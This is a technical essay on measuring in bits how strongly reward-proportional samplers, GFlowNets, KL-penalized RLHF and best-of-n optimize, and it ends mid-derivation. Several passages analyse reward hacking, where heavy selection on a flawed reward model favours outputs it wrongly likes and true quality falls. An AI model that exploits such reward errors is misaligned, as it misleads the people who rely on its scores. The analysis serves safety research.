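# How strongly reward-proportional sampling optimizes, measured in bits

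## Sampling in proportion to reward

A reward-proportional sampler draws each output with probability proportional to its reward, or to some power of its reward. The output can be anything that a function can score, such as a molecule, a paragraph or a plan. An ordinary optimizer searches for the highest-scoring output, while the sampler also produces lower-scoring outputs, but less often. The exponent on the reward controls how much less often. The reward has no influence when the exponent is zero, and the sampler behaves almost like the optimizer when the exponent is very large.

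Reward-proportional samplers come up in at least two parts of machine learning. Researchers in drug discovery use them to get a varied batch of promising molecules to test. The standard method for fine-tuning a language model on human preferences would also ideally produce a reward-proportional sampler, although people usually describe that method as maximizing reward. In both cases the reward tends to be an imperfect proxy for what people want, so it helps to measure how strongly a given sampler optimizes it, and bits are a natural unit for this.

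### The formula

The definition needs a starting point and a score. The starting point is the reference distribution, p0: the distribution of outputs before any selection by reward, such as a uniform draw over all objects or the outputs of a pretrained language model. The score is a positive reward R(x). With exponent β, the sampler draws x with probability

pβ(x) = p0(x) · R(x)^β / Z(β)

where Z(β) is the average of R^β under p0, the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Dividing the formula for one output by the formula for another removes Z(β) and leaves the effect of the exponent in plain view:

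pβ(x) / pβ(y) = (p0(x) / p0(y)) · (R(x) / R(y))^β

Suppose x has twice the reward of y. At β = 0, reward has no effect and the sampler returns the reference distribution, p0. At β = 1, sampling is proportional to reward, which doubles the odds of x over y relative to p0. At β = 5, those odds are multiplied by 32. As β grows without limit, nearly all the probability goes to the outputs with the maximum reward, and outputs that tie for the maximum share it in proportion to their probabilities under p0. Physicists would call β an inverse temperature, so lowering the temperature makes the sampler more selective.

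### Generative flow networks

The purest example of reward-proportional sampling is the generative flow network, or GFlowNet, a neural sampler. *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Bengio, Jain and colleagues, 2021) introduced it with drug discovery as the motivating application. In drug discovery, a laboratory tests molecules in large batches over a few rounds, and a cheap model scores candidates between rounds. Those scores are uncertain, so a batch of near-copies of the top-scoring molecule wastes a round. Reinforcement learning tends to produce such a batch because the policy with the highest expected reward generates a single molecule.

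A GFlowNet builds each object step by step, such as by attaching one chemical fragment at a time. Every partly built object can be thought of as a junction, and every possible next step as a pipe leading from it. *GFlowNet Foundations* (Bengio, Deleu and colleagues, 2021) compares the flow to a stream of particles that enter at the empty object and run along the pipes to the exit. Each finished object x drains off an amount equal to its reward, R(x), and at every junction the flow in equals the flow out, so the flow entering at the start equals the sum of all the rewards. To generate an object, the sampler starts from the empty object and picks each next step with probability equal to the flow through that pipe divided by the flow through the junction. The original paper has a proof that x then comes out with probability R(x) divided by the sum of all the rewards.

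The bookkeeping matters because most objects have more than one construction route. Suppose three finished molecules, AA, AB and BB, each have reward 1. AB can be built from A or from B, while the other two have one route each. A method that treats every route as a separate branch of a tree samples AB with probability 1/2, twice that of AA or BB. In the flow network, half of AB's one unit of reward arrives through A and half through B. A therefore carries 1.5 of the total flow of 3, and 1 of that 1.5 goes on to AA, so AA is sampled with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, as are the other two. Bengio and colleagues point out that for real molecules the tree method's error can grow exponentially with size, because larger molecules have many more routes leading to them.

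Because the number of routes to a finished object does not affect its probability of being sampled, the reference distribution of a GFlowNet is uniform over finished objects. Training on R^β instead of R, with β above 1, makes sampling more selective. In the molecule task of the original paper, an exponent of 4 shifted the rewards of the samples upward compared with an exponent of 1, and *QGFN* (2024), a later paper on greedier GFlowNets, describes exponents far above 1 as typical. This description of sampling is exact only for perfectly balanced flows, which a trained network approximates.

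Ordinary reinforcement learning can reach the same distribution after a small change. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) divides each outcome's reward by the probability that the current policy gives that outcome. This stops frequent outcomes from getting larger updates just because they are frequent, which would otherwise keep increasing the lead of whichever outcome is ahead. The distribution proportional to reward then becomes a fixed point of an idealized version of training.

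### Two doors

Sampling in proportion to reward can favor high rewards only weakly, as an example in *QGFN* shows. An agent chooses between two doors. The left door leads to 100 more doors, each hiding a reward of 1, and the right door leads to a single door hiding a reward of 100. Both branches have a flow (total reward) of 100, so a GFlowNet chooses each branch half the time. A maximizer always goes right, because the reward there is 100 rather than 1.

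Sampling in proportion to reward draws the large reward half the time, on average. This is about fifty times as often as under the uniform reference, which draws it once in 101 draws, but the other half of the draws still give a reward of 1. Raising the reward to a modest power β before sampling can bring the sampler close to a maximizer. The chance of the large reward is then 100^β / (100 + 100^β), which is 1 in 11 at β = 0.5, 10 in 11 at β = 1.5 and 100 in 101 at β = 2.

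It is enough because one reward is much larger than the rest. *QGFN* also describes a case closer to real molecular design, with a million molecules at reward 0.9 and a dozen at reward 1. At β = 1, the dozen together get about one draw in 75,000. To give them half the draws, β has to rise to about 108, because a reward advantage of 11% must make up for a population some 83,000 times larger. How close a sampler is to picking the maximum therefore depends not only on the exponent but also on how many outputs there are at each level of reward and how far apart the levels are.

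### The exponential tilt

Many scores can be negative, including those of the reward models that developers use to train language models, and a negative number cannot serve as R. Setting R(x) = exp(r(x)) gets around this, and the sampler becomes

pβ(x) = p0(x) · exp(β · r(x)) / Z(β)

This is the exponential tilt of p0. How much it changes the odds between two outcomes depends on the difference in their r, whereas before it depended on the ratio of their R. Physicists call the tilt the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces how researchers in control theory, reinforcement learning and language modeling each arrived at it, largely independently.

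It matters for language models because of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a reward model to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. They then train the language model to score well on that reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q‖p0), which is the average of log(q/p0) over outputs drawn from q. It is zero when q and p0 are the same and positive otherwise. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that the penalty changes the nature of the problem. Without it, the optimum puts all its probability on the top-scoring text or texts, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

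With the penalty, the developer maximizes, over all distributions q,

(average of r under q) − (1/β) · KL(q‖p0)

Rearranging the formula for the tilt gives r = (1/β) · log(pβ/p0) + (1/β) · log Z(β). Put that in place of r, and p0 cancels:

objective = (1/β) · log Z(β) − (1/β) · KL(q‖pβ)

The first term does not depend on q, and the second reaches its best value, zero, only when q = pβ, so the tilt is the unique optimum. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) has the same short proof, and Dymetman adds the condition it needs, that the average of exp(β·r) under p0 must be finite. This holds whenever the set of outputs is finite or the reward has an upper limit.

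An ideally trained RLHF model is therefore a sampler, not a maximizer. At the optimum of the penalized objective, every output that p0 can produce keeps some probability, so Sinha and colleagues' claim that collapse onto a few outcomes is inevitable whatever the entropy regularization cannot be right for that optimum. Sampling exactly from the tilt would require summing over every possible continuation of a text, which is infeasible, so real methods approximate it.

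β has two conflicting meanings in this literature. Korbak and colleagues, like many RLHF papers, use it for the weight on the KL penalty, so a large β means weak selection. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) and *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) weight the penalty by 1/β instead. From here on, β means the exponent, or inverse temperature, so a larger β means stronger selection, and a penalty weight of 0.1 corresponds to β = 10.

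How large must β be before the tilt amounts to picking the maximum? *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), on the loss of variety in models trained with checkable rewards, contains a bound that answers this. If the best option beats every other by at least Δ, and its probability under the reference is π, then the tilt gives it at least

π / (π + (1 − π) · exp(−β·Δ))

If the reference produces an option once in 1,000 draws and Δ = 1, a β of 11.5 guarantees that option 99% of the probability. For an option produced once in a million draws, a β of 18.4 is enough. When the reward is pass or fail, all passing outputs tie, and as β grows the distribution approaches the reference with the failures filtered out. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a trained network may be unable to represent that filtered distribution, and that raising β can then make it concentrate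 on fewer and fewer of the valid outputs.

### Bits, and why the amount matters

Each bit of selection halves the fraction of outcomes that remain. In the 2008 essay *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed taking the probability that chance alone would do at least as well as the actual outcome, then calculating the base-2 logarithm of its reciprocal. An outcome that chance would match or beat once in 1,024 tries counts as 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2^10. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) instead measures optimization by the KL divergence from the reference distribution. Keeping only the top 1/1,024 of samples is 10 bits by that measure too, but the two measures differ for samplers without a sharp cutoff.

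The amount of optimization matters because rewards have errors, and selection favors candidates whose rewards are too high as well as candidates that are good. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. As more candidates compete on an imperfect score, it becomes more likely that the winner was selected because its score was too high.

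A small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has just three possible outputs. A good one (true quality 0.9) and a middling one (0.6) each make up 49% of the reference. The remaining 2% is a bad output (0.4) with a feature that the reward model wrongly likes. Their rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the bad output narrowly comes first. Applying the exponential tilt to these numbers gives:

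| β | Good | Middling | Bad | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 30 | 91.8% | 1.4% | 6.8% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 100 | 76.8% | 0% | 23.2% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 200 | 31.0% | 0% | 69.0% | 0.634 | 0.555 |

Moderate selection helps a good deal, mostly by removing mediocre output. Above a β of about 30, the reward keeps rising slowly while true quality falls, and above about 120 the sampler does worse than no selection.

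Not every imperfect reward produces this rise and fall. A reward that is too high by the same constant everywhere still ranks outputs perfectly, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes, so no amount of selection on it does harm. The outcome depends on which outputs the errors favor. Khalaf and colleagues show that, for a broad family of selection methods, true quality can also improve throughout, decline from the start, or dip and then recover.

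If true performance has a peak, the practical question is how many bits of optimization it takes to reach it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which pursuing a fixed, flawed objective with enough capability leads to catastrophe, while random behavior is safe and the right limit on capability gives valuable results. OpenAI reported that in tasks such as summarization, its reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats of divergence, or 14.4 bits, before true performance began to drop. A better reward model moves that point only slowly. In the model that Aouad and colleagues analyze, the divergence worth allowing grows with the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons behind the reward, so a thousand times as much data would justify only about 10 more bits.

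## Ways to count the bits, and objections to them

Tail bits measure how highly a single output ranks. Average and worst-case selection bits measure how far a whole sampler shifts probabilities from the reference distribution, p0. These measures can differ more than a hundredfold on the same sampler, so a bit count means little unless the reader knows which measure was used.

### Three measures

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, starts from a car. Of all the ways to arrange the atoms of a Toyota Corolla, almost none make a car, and fewer still make one that a driver would like as much. To measure the optimization behind the Corolla, he counts the arrangements at least as good and divides by the number of all arrangements. With Y standing for a random draw from p0, this becomes

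tail bits of x = −log2 P(R(Y) ≥ R(x))

Only the order of the rewards matters, so replacing R with its square or logarithm changes nothing. One can score a sampler by averaging the tail bits over its draws.

That average is above zero even without selection. Suppose the reward is continuous, so that ties have probability zero. For one draw from p0, let U be the chance that a second draw beats it. U is then uniform between 0 and 1, and −ln U has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. An unselected draw therefore averages 1 nat, or 1.44 tail bits. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, also turns reward ranks into exponential variables to study methods that keep the best of several samples. Alex Altair's 2023 post *Draft: Introduction to optimization* puts the default at one bit, because a random state has an even chance of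 ranking above the median. One bit is the median of the tail bits, and the mean is higher because the distribution has a long upper tail. Ties lower the mean. If all outputs had the same reward, each would have zero tail bits.

Average selection bits are the KL divergence of the sampler from the reference, in base 2:

average selection bits = Σ pβ(x) · log2( pβ(x) / p0(x) )

Bits measured by the KL divergence between the sampler and p0 are zero when the sampler is p0, so they need no baseline. An anonymous comment under Yudkowsky's post had already suggested using a KL divergence instead of a plain count.

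Worst-case selection bits replace the average by the maximum:

worst-case selection bits = log2 of the largest value of pβ(x) / p0(x)

A sampler with 10 worst-case bits makes no output or set of outputs more than 1,024 times as likely as p0 does. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) treats the average and worst-case measures as members of one family of divergences, with a parameter called the order. The order is 1 for the average, which is the KL divergence, and infinity for the worst case. The divergence never falls as the order rises, so the average never exceeds the worst case.

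### A million plans

Take a million equally likely plans. Ten of them have reward 1,000 and the other 999,990 have reward 1. Sampling with probability proportional to R^β gives:

| β | Draws that go to the top ten | Mean tail bits | Average selection bits | Worst-case selection bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% | 0.0002 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.99% | 0.16 | 0.084 | 9.95 |
| 1.5 | 24.0% | 3.99 | 3.20 | 14.55 |
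| 2 | 90.9% | 15.10 | 14.66 | 16.47 |
| 3 | 99.99% | 16.61 | 16.61 | 16.61 |

At β = 1 the sampler hardly differs from a random draw. Each top plan is 990 times as likely as before, which is why the worst-case measure is 10 bits, but the top plans were so rare to begin with that together they still make up only 1% of draws. The average selection is therefore only 0.084 bits, compared with 14.7 bits at β = 2. Most of the change happens around β = 1.67, where the ten top plans together have the same weight as all the others combined.

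A top plan has 16.6 tail bits whatever β was, so a lucky draw from a weak sampler can have the same number of tail bits as a typical draw from a strong one. The tail bits of a single draw measure only that outcome, and describing the sampler requires averaging them over many draws.

The ceiling is log2(100,000), or 16.6 bits, because the top ten plans make up one plan in 100,000. Raising β cannot exceed this ceiling because the ten plans are tied. A sampler that always returned one particular top plan would have 19.9 average selection bits, but the extra 3.3 bits would come from choosing among equally good plans.

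### How the measures relate

Dividing the sampler's formula by p0 leaves

pβ(x) / p0(x) = R(x)^β / Z(β)

The right-hand side depends on x only through its reward, so two outputs with equal rewards have equal ratios. The KL divergence between the two distributions of rewards therefore equals the divergence between the two distributions of outputs. Van Erven and Harremoës show that, in general, discarding detail can lower a divergence but never raise it. Mroueh has to assume either that no two outputs share a reward, or that some random rule can rebuild the outputs from their rewards. For a reward-proportional sampler, such a rule always exists, because one can draw from p0 among the outputs that have the given reward.

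The ratio also rises with reward, which puts a limit on it. Every output that scores at least as high as x has a ratio at least as large as that of x. The sampler's total probability on those outputs is therefore at least the ratio of x times their total probability under p0. That total probability cannot exceed 1, so

log2( pβ(x) / p0(x) ) ≤ tail bits of x

An output's selection bits never exceed its tail bits. Averaged over the sampler's draws, selection bits therefore cannot exceed mean tail bits. Worst-case selection bits also cannot exceed the tail bits of the best output, which gives the ceiling of 16.6 bits.

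There is a bound from below as well. Let X be the tail score of an output in nats, and let T be its average over the sampler's draws. *Stochastic interventions, sensitivity analysis, and optimal transport* (2024) has a proof that moving the average of any quantity X to T costs, for every number λ, at least

λ·T − ln(average of exp(λ·X) under p0)

nats of KL divergence. With a continuous reward, X has the exponential distribution under p0, and the average in the brackets is 1/(1 − λ) for λ below 1. The cost is then at least λ·T + ln(1 − λ). This is largest at λ = 1 − 1/T, which gives

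T − 1 − ln T ≤ KL(pβ‖p0) ≤ T

in nats. At T = 1, the score of an unselected draw, the lower bound is zero, as it should be. A sampler whose draws average 20 tail bits must have between 14.8 and 20 average selection bits.

Ties make X smaller under p0, so the lower bound still holds when T is 1 or more. In the plan example at β = 2, the bound is 10.3 bits and the true value is 14.7. When T is below 1, the bound can fail if there are ties. At β = 1, the mean tail score is only 0.11 nats, and the formula gives a lower bound of 1.29 nats on the divergence, which is 22 times the true value.

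A sharp cutoff brings the measures close together. A quantilizer draws at random from the top fraction q of p0, ranked by reward. It makes every surviving output 1/q times as likely and drops the rest, so its average and worst-case selection bits are both log2(1/q). Van Erven and Harremoës get the same value for every order of Rényi divergence. At the 10-bit cutoff, which keeps the top 1/1,024, the mean tail bits are 11.44 when the reward is continuous, because the survivors still differ in rank among themselves, as unselected draws do.

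### Adding up over steps

Suppose an output has two parts that p0 draws independently, and its reward is the product of a reward for each part. The sampler then draws the parts independently too, and the ratio pβ/p0 for the whole output is the product of the ratios for the parts. Its logarithm is a sum, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so

KL for the whole = KL for part 1 + KL for part 2

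van Erven and Harremoës prove this at every order, which covers worst-case selection bits. The two measures can drift a long way apart as steps accumulate. A sampler that solves a hundred separate copies of the million-plan problem at β = 1 has 8.4 average selection bits in total and 995 worst-case bits.

Each word in a text depends on the words before it, but the log-ratio for the whole text is still the sum of the log-ratios for its words. The average selection bits of the text are therefore the sum of the average bits at each step. A model that shifts its next-word probabilities by 0.01 bits on average accumulates 10 bits over 1,000 words, so a KL figure for whole responses depends on their length. For worst-case bits, adding up the maximum at each step gives only an upper limit, because there may be no single text that reaches the maximum at every step.

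Tail bits for separate parts do not always add up to the tail bits for the whole. Altair's *Draft* ranks the results of three coin flips by the number of heads. Three heads have a 1/8 chance and score 3 bits. Two heads score only 1 bit, because half of all results have at least two heads, but counting each coin separately would give 2 bits. The joint ranking treats any two heads as equally good, so it also counts results that do worse on one coin and better on another.

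### Reference, effort, rank and surprise

All these measures depend on the reference distribution. If we add 999 million plans with reward 1 to the original million, a top plan has 26.6 tail bits instead of 16.6, though it is no better. At β = 2, the average selection bits fall from 14.7 to 0.18, because there are a thousand times as many ordinary plans and the ten top plans are sampled much less often. Altair's *Draft* accepts that there may be no objective choice of reference distribution. A rocket that carries samples home from another planet looks astonishing compared with a uniform distribution over all of space, but much less so compared with the orbits its fuel allows.

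The bit count's dependence on the reference distribution is less of a problem for samplers than for cars or rockets. A pretrained language model, which a developer can sample as often as needed, is a definite distribution, and so is the uniform distribution over finished molecules. Comparing bit counts across different references is still unsafe, because ten bits of selection applied to a model that already writes good summaries have a different result than ten bits applied to one that rarely does.

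The main complaint about Yudkowsky's measure in 2008 was that it ignores effort. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, objected that a tiny target in a gigantic space can be trivial to hit. A simple program can find it if the space is smooth and slopes toward the optimum, while a bigger target in a smaller space may be practically impossible to find if nothing in the space indicates where it is. Phil Goetz gave the example of finding the vector of smallest length, where adding dimensions or widening the range makes the space arbitrarily large without making the problem harder. Tim Tyler pointed out that a measure that ignores time and the number of trials will usually rank exhaustive search as the best method.

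Yudkowsky replied that optimization power, the difficulty of a problem and intelligence are separate. On this view, intelligence is efficient optimization, so a measure of it would divide the bits by the resources spent. The chess computer Deep Blue optimizes afresh in every game, although its programmers only have to press a button. Legg objected that the post had offered the bits as a way to quantify the power of a mind, and that a very simple program can have an enormous score without being a powerful mind. Legg seems right about minds, but for selection on a flawed reward, the resources spent hardly matter. An output with an inflated reward does the same damage whether the sampler reached it by following a slope or by trying everything.

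Tail bits depend only on an outcome's rank, not on how much better it is than the others. If the top ten plans had reward 10 instead of 1,000, each would still have 16.6 tail bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a May 2023 review on the discussion site LessWrong, calls this a defect because coming second out of three should count for more when second is almost as good as first. Altair's *Draft* disagrees, arguing that utilities are for choosing between gambles and that an ordering is enough to tell whether a system has moved up. Average selection bits partly avoid the problem because a reward-proportional sampler responds to the size of the rewards. With the top reward cut to 10, the average at β = 2 falls from 14.7 bits to 0.005.

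The review also tries to build utility into tail bits. It takes the reference's expected utility above that of the worst outcome, finds the share that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one obtained, and uses minus the logarithm of that share as the new measure. This measure fails badly on the million plans. The top ten supply all of the reward above the minimum, so the share is 1 and a top plan gets zero bits. If we add an imaginary, terrible outcome with no chance of occurring and make it worse and worse, the measure rises toward 16.6 bits and the formula approaches ordinary tail bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gets the direction of this effect wrong when it says that such an addition can make the measure as low as one likes.

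A more philosophical objection concerns surprise. In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Garrett Baker argued that if optimization is improbability, then learning how an optimizer works should make its results less optimized, and nothing would be an optimizer to someone who knew everything. One reply uses a robot that tidies a room. Suppose the room would have only a 1/2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot. If the robot leaves it tidy, that counts as 11 bits. None of those bits come from uncertainty about the robot, and becoming surer that the room would otherwise have stayed untidy raises the number. Anyone who distrusts counterfactuals can run the experiment both with and without the robot. This is easy with a sampler, since drawing from p0 is the experiment without the reward.

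A comment under *Measuring Optimization Power* compares tail bits to p-values, which also count results more extreme than the one observed. If every real optimizer achieved at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result would be evidence that no optimizer was at work, even though chance alone does that well only once in 1,024 tries. The commenter wanted the ratio of the actual result's probabilities under the two hypotheses. For a known sampler, that ratio is pβ(x)/p0(x), and its average logarithm is the average selection bits, which measure how much evidence a draw gives on average about whether it came from the sampler or from p0. At β = 1 in the plan example, the average is 0.084 bits per draw, so reaching odds of 100 to 1 would take about 80 draws.

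### Six requirements that lead back to expected utility

Could some better formula take account of utilities and still count in something like bits? A second LessWrong post, from August 2023, gives a mostly negative answer. It considers measures that depend on the reference p0, the distribution q that the optimizer brings about, and a utility function u over a finite set of outcomes. The requirements are:

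- The measure changes continuously with p0, q and u.
- Multiplying u by a positive constant makes no difference.
- Adding a constant to u makes no difference.
- The measure is zero if q has the same expected utility as p0.
- A q with higher expected utility always scores higher.
- A random mixture of two distributions scores the matching average of their scores.

Each sounds reasonable. Together they leave only expected utility, shifted so that p0 scores zero and stretched by some positive factor.

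The proof is short. The last requirement makes the measure an average over q of some score for each outcome. The fifth makes that average rank all distributions exactly as expected utility does. By a standard theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, the score must then be the utility, up to an added constant and a positive scale factor. The fourth requirement fixes the constant. The scale factor may still depend on p0 and u in complicated ways, which leaves some room for an interesting choice. The simplest choice divides the gain in expected utility by the gap between the best and worst outcomes. For the million plans, with reward as utility, this gives the share of draws that go to the top ten, minus 1 in 100,000, which is not a number of bits in any meaningful sense.

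So any measure that differs from expected utility has to break a requirement. Mean tail bits break three: continuity, the zero and the ranking by expected utility. For example, if three equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 3 and 4, getting 3 for certain has higher expected utility than a coin flip between 0 and 4, but it scores 0.58 bits and the coin flip scores 0.79. KL divergence has the cruder fault of not depending on utility at all. A sampler that always returned the same plan would have 19.9 average selection bits even if the plan were ordinary.

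Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in the theory of agents, proposed a repair that the August post sets out. Start with a measure of disturbance that has no goal in it, such as KL divergence. Then define the optimization in q as the least disturbance that would do at least as well:

minimum over q′ of KL(p0‖q′), where q′ must have at least the expected utility of q

This gives no credit for unnecessary disturbance. The sampler stuck on one ordinary plan now scores zero, because p0 does at least as well with no disturbance. When an action lowers expected utility, the post subtracts the least disturbance needed to bring it back to the level of p0. The combined measure meets every requirement except the one about mixtures. Without that requirement, a distribution's score is no longer an average of scores for single outcomes, so the measure has no counterpart to the tail bits of a single draw.

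### The tilt as the least disturbance

Garrabrant's formula averages over p0. If KL(q′‖p0) takes the place of KL(p0‖q′), so that the average runs over the new distribution, the least-disturbance distribution is the exponential tilt. The identity that made the tilt the optimum of the KL-penalized objective shows why. Multiplied by β and rearranged, it reads, for any distribution q:

KL(q‖p0) = KL(q‖pβ) + β · (average of r under q) − ln Z(β)

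Let m be the average of r under the tilt, and suppose q does at least as well. The first term on the right is never negative and β is at least zero, so

KL(q‖p0) ≥ β·m − ln Z(β) = KL(pβ‖p0)

Equality requires KL(q‖pβ) = 0, which means q is the tilt. Every other distribution that reaches an average reward of m diverges more from p0. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives this proof for a sampler that lowers a score instead of raising it, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* proves the version in which the average reward must equal m exactly. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the conditions for finding β from a target m. A target no higher than the average under p0 needs no tilt, and each higher target within the tilt's range determines a single β.

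*On Minimum Divergence for Distribution Reconstruction* (2026) traces the principle of minimum divergence to Jaynes, who in 1957 proposed choosing the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the known averages. This is equivalent to choosing the one that diverges least from a uniform reference. Kullback, and later Csiszár, developed the version with an arbitrary reference.

For the tilt, the average selection bits equal the smallest KL divergence that can achieve the sampler's average reward. Any training method that reaches the same average with a larger KL divergence has changed the distribution more than it needed to. Samplers that use R^β are tilts with r = ln R, so they minimize KL divergence for a given average of log reward. With more than two levels of reward, however, a different distribution may reach the same average of R itself with less divergence.

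The direction of the KL divergence matters a good deal. In the million-plan example, both versions of the minimum pick out the same distributions, because there are only two levels of reward, but they assign them different numbers of bits. At β = 1, 2 and 3, Garrabrant's version gives 0.014, 3.46 and 13.3 bits, while average selection bits are 0.084, 14.7 and 16.6. Beyond that, Garrabrant's version grows without limit, by about 10 bits for each unit of β, because it averages over the ordinary plans that p0 produces and the sampler almost never picks. It would be infinite for a quantilizer, which never picks them. With more levels of reward, the two versions also have different optimal distributions. Garrabrant's divides p0(x) by a constant minus a multiple of u(x), while the tilt multiplies p0(x) by an exponential. Average selection bits, which use the reverse direction, are more useful for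 measuring how far a sampler's own draws reach into the tail.

### Utility as description length

John Wentworth found another route from utility to bits, which *Towards Measures of Optimisation* examines. An efficient code uses short descriptions for likely outcomes and long ones for unlikely outcomes: an outcome with probability M(x) takes −log2 M(x) bits. Choose M(x) = 2^u(x) / S, where S is the sum of 2^u over all outcomes. Then

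description length of x = log2 S − u(x)

The first term is the same for every outcome, so maximizing expected utility is the same as minimizing the average length of the world's description in this code. Each additional unit of expected utility shortens that average by one bit.

Description-length bits depend on the units of utility. If a plan's reward is its utility, a top plan's description is 999 bits shorter than an ordinary plan's. If the same rewards are expressed in thousands, the difference shrinks to 0.999 bits, though an expected-utility maximizer would make the same choices. For this reason the review rejects description length as a measure of how strongly something optimizes. Tail bits would be 16.6 in either unit.

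Wentworth's formula does show neatly what separates a maximizer from a sampler. The average description length of outcomes drawn from q splits into two parts:

average description length = entropy of q + KL(q‖M)

Minimizing the sum of the KL term and the entropy puts all the probability on the outcomes with the highest utility. Minimizing only the KL term gives q = M, which is an exponential tilt of the uniform distribution with β = ln 2. The maximizer differs from the sampler only in that its objective also includes the entropy.

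One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suspected that real systems choose by something like an exponential weighting instead of a strict maximum. The size of the utilities would then matter, because it determines which differences are large enough to affect the choice. In the tilt, β sets the scale for these differences, since r appears only multiplied by β. Doubling r and halving β leaves every probability, and therefore every count of selection bits, unchanged, but doubling r alone makes the sampler more selective.

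## Exact calculations: from reward exponent to bits

For the million plans, raising β from 1 to 2 increased the average selection bits from 0.084 to 14.7. With other reward distributions, the same change can add a third of a bit or hundreds of bits. Four common reward distributions have exact formulas for the selection bits, all derived from one short calculation.

### The recipe

Let r stand for the log-reward, ln R, so that a sampler using R^β is an exponential tilt of p0. Its average selection in nats is the expression already found for the least disturbance:

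KL(pβ‖p0) = β·m(β) − ln Z(β)

where m(β) is the average of r over the sampler's draws. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, use this formula to predict the divergence of an ideally trained language model before any training. They sample from the original model, score the samples, and compute both terms from the scores. The method needs a finite Z(β), which one of the shapes below does not always have.

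The slope of ln Z(β) is m(β), and the slope of m(β) is the variance of r over the sampler's draws. The divergence therefore grows at the rate

β × (variance of r over the sampler's draws)

Raising β adds bits only while the draws still differ in reward. In the million-plan example, the variance is large only around β = 1.67, so most of the bits are added there.

### Pass or fail

Suppose that R is 1 for outputs that pass a test and 0 for the rest, and that a share s of the reference passes. Then Z(β) = s for every positive β, and each passing output becomes 1/s times as likely. The average selection is exactly −log2 s, which is 3.32 bits if 10% of the reference passes and 19.9 bits if one output in a million does. Increasing β changes nothing, because any positive β already removes every failure. The sampler is a quantilizer with q = s, and its tail bits and worst-case bits are also −log2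 s.

Developers who train language models on checkable answers usually put the same 0 or 1 into an exponential tilt. Failures then keep some probability. The tilt multiplies the odds of passing by e^β, and if the success rate rises from s to s′, the cost is

s′ · log2(s′/s) + (1 − s′) · log2((1 − s′)/(1 − s))

This is the KL divergence between two biased coins. Tan and Hong (2025) prove in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* that the divergence between any two tilts of the same pass/fail reward reduces to this form. This holds because tilting never changes the relative probabilities among passing outputs or among failing ones.

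Raising the success rate from 10% to 90% multiplies the odds by 81, from 1/9 to 9, so β must be ln 81, or 4.39. This amounts to 2.54 bits of optimization, out of a maximum of 3.32. Reaching 99% requires a β of 6.79, for a total of 3.21 bits.

Tan and Hong also analyze the sampler during an idealized version of training, natural gradient flow, in which the model is an exact tilt at every moment. In the terms used here, the exponent after training time t is β·(1 − e^(−t/β)). With β = 10, a run that stops at t = 10 has an effective exponent of 6.3. Stopping early and penalizing divergence more heavily would therefore produce the same family of samplers, at least in this idealized setting.

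### Bounded rewards

Next, let R be uniform between 0 and 1 under the reference. The average of R^β is 1/(β + 1), and the average of ln R over the sampler's draws is −1/(β + 1). The recipe gives

KL(pβ‖p0) = ln(β + 1) − β/(β + 1)

in nats. In bits, this is 0.28 at β = 1, 2.1 at β = 10, 5.2 at β = 100 and 8.5 at β = 1,000. Once β is large, each doubling adds about one bit, and reaching 20 bits takes a β of about 2.9 million. An exponential tilt of an r that is uniform between 0 and 1 behaves in much the same way, with a divergence close to ln β − 1 nats at large β.

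The growth is slow because the sampler has already moved close to the maximum, where its draws hardly differ in reward. The rate depends on how thinly the reference covers outputs near the maximum. If the share of p0 with r within ε of its maximum shrinks like ε^k, then at large β the variance of r is about k/β². The divergence therefore grows at the rate k/β, which adds k bits for each doubling of β. The uniform reward has k = 1. A molecule whose reward is the product of ten independent uniform scores has k = 10, and its bits are exactly ten times those of a single score. If outputs with a combined probability s tie for the maximum, the bits level off at −log2 s, as they do for a pass/fail test.

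For some bounded rewards, the divergence grows faster than logarithmically in β. If the share within ε of the maximum reward shrank like exp(−1/ε), faster than any power of ε, the divergence would grow roughly like the square root of β.

### The best of n draws

Best-of-n, a popular way to improve a language model's answers, draws n answers from the reference and keeps the one with the highest reward. It has no exponent, but it is a reward-proportional sampler.

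Let F(x) be the percentile rank of x: the share of the reference that scores below it. Suppose that no two draws tie. For x to be the winner, one of the n draws must be x and the other n − 1 must score lower. The winner's distribution is therefore

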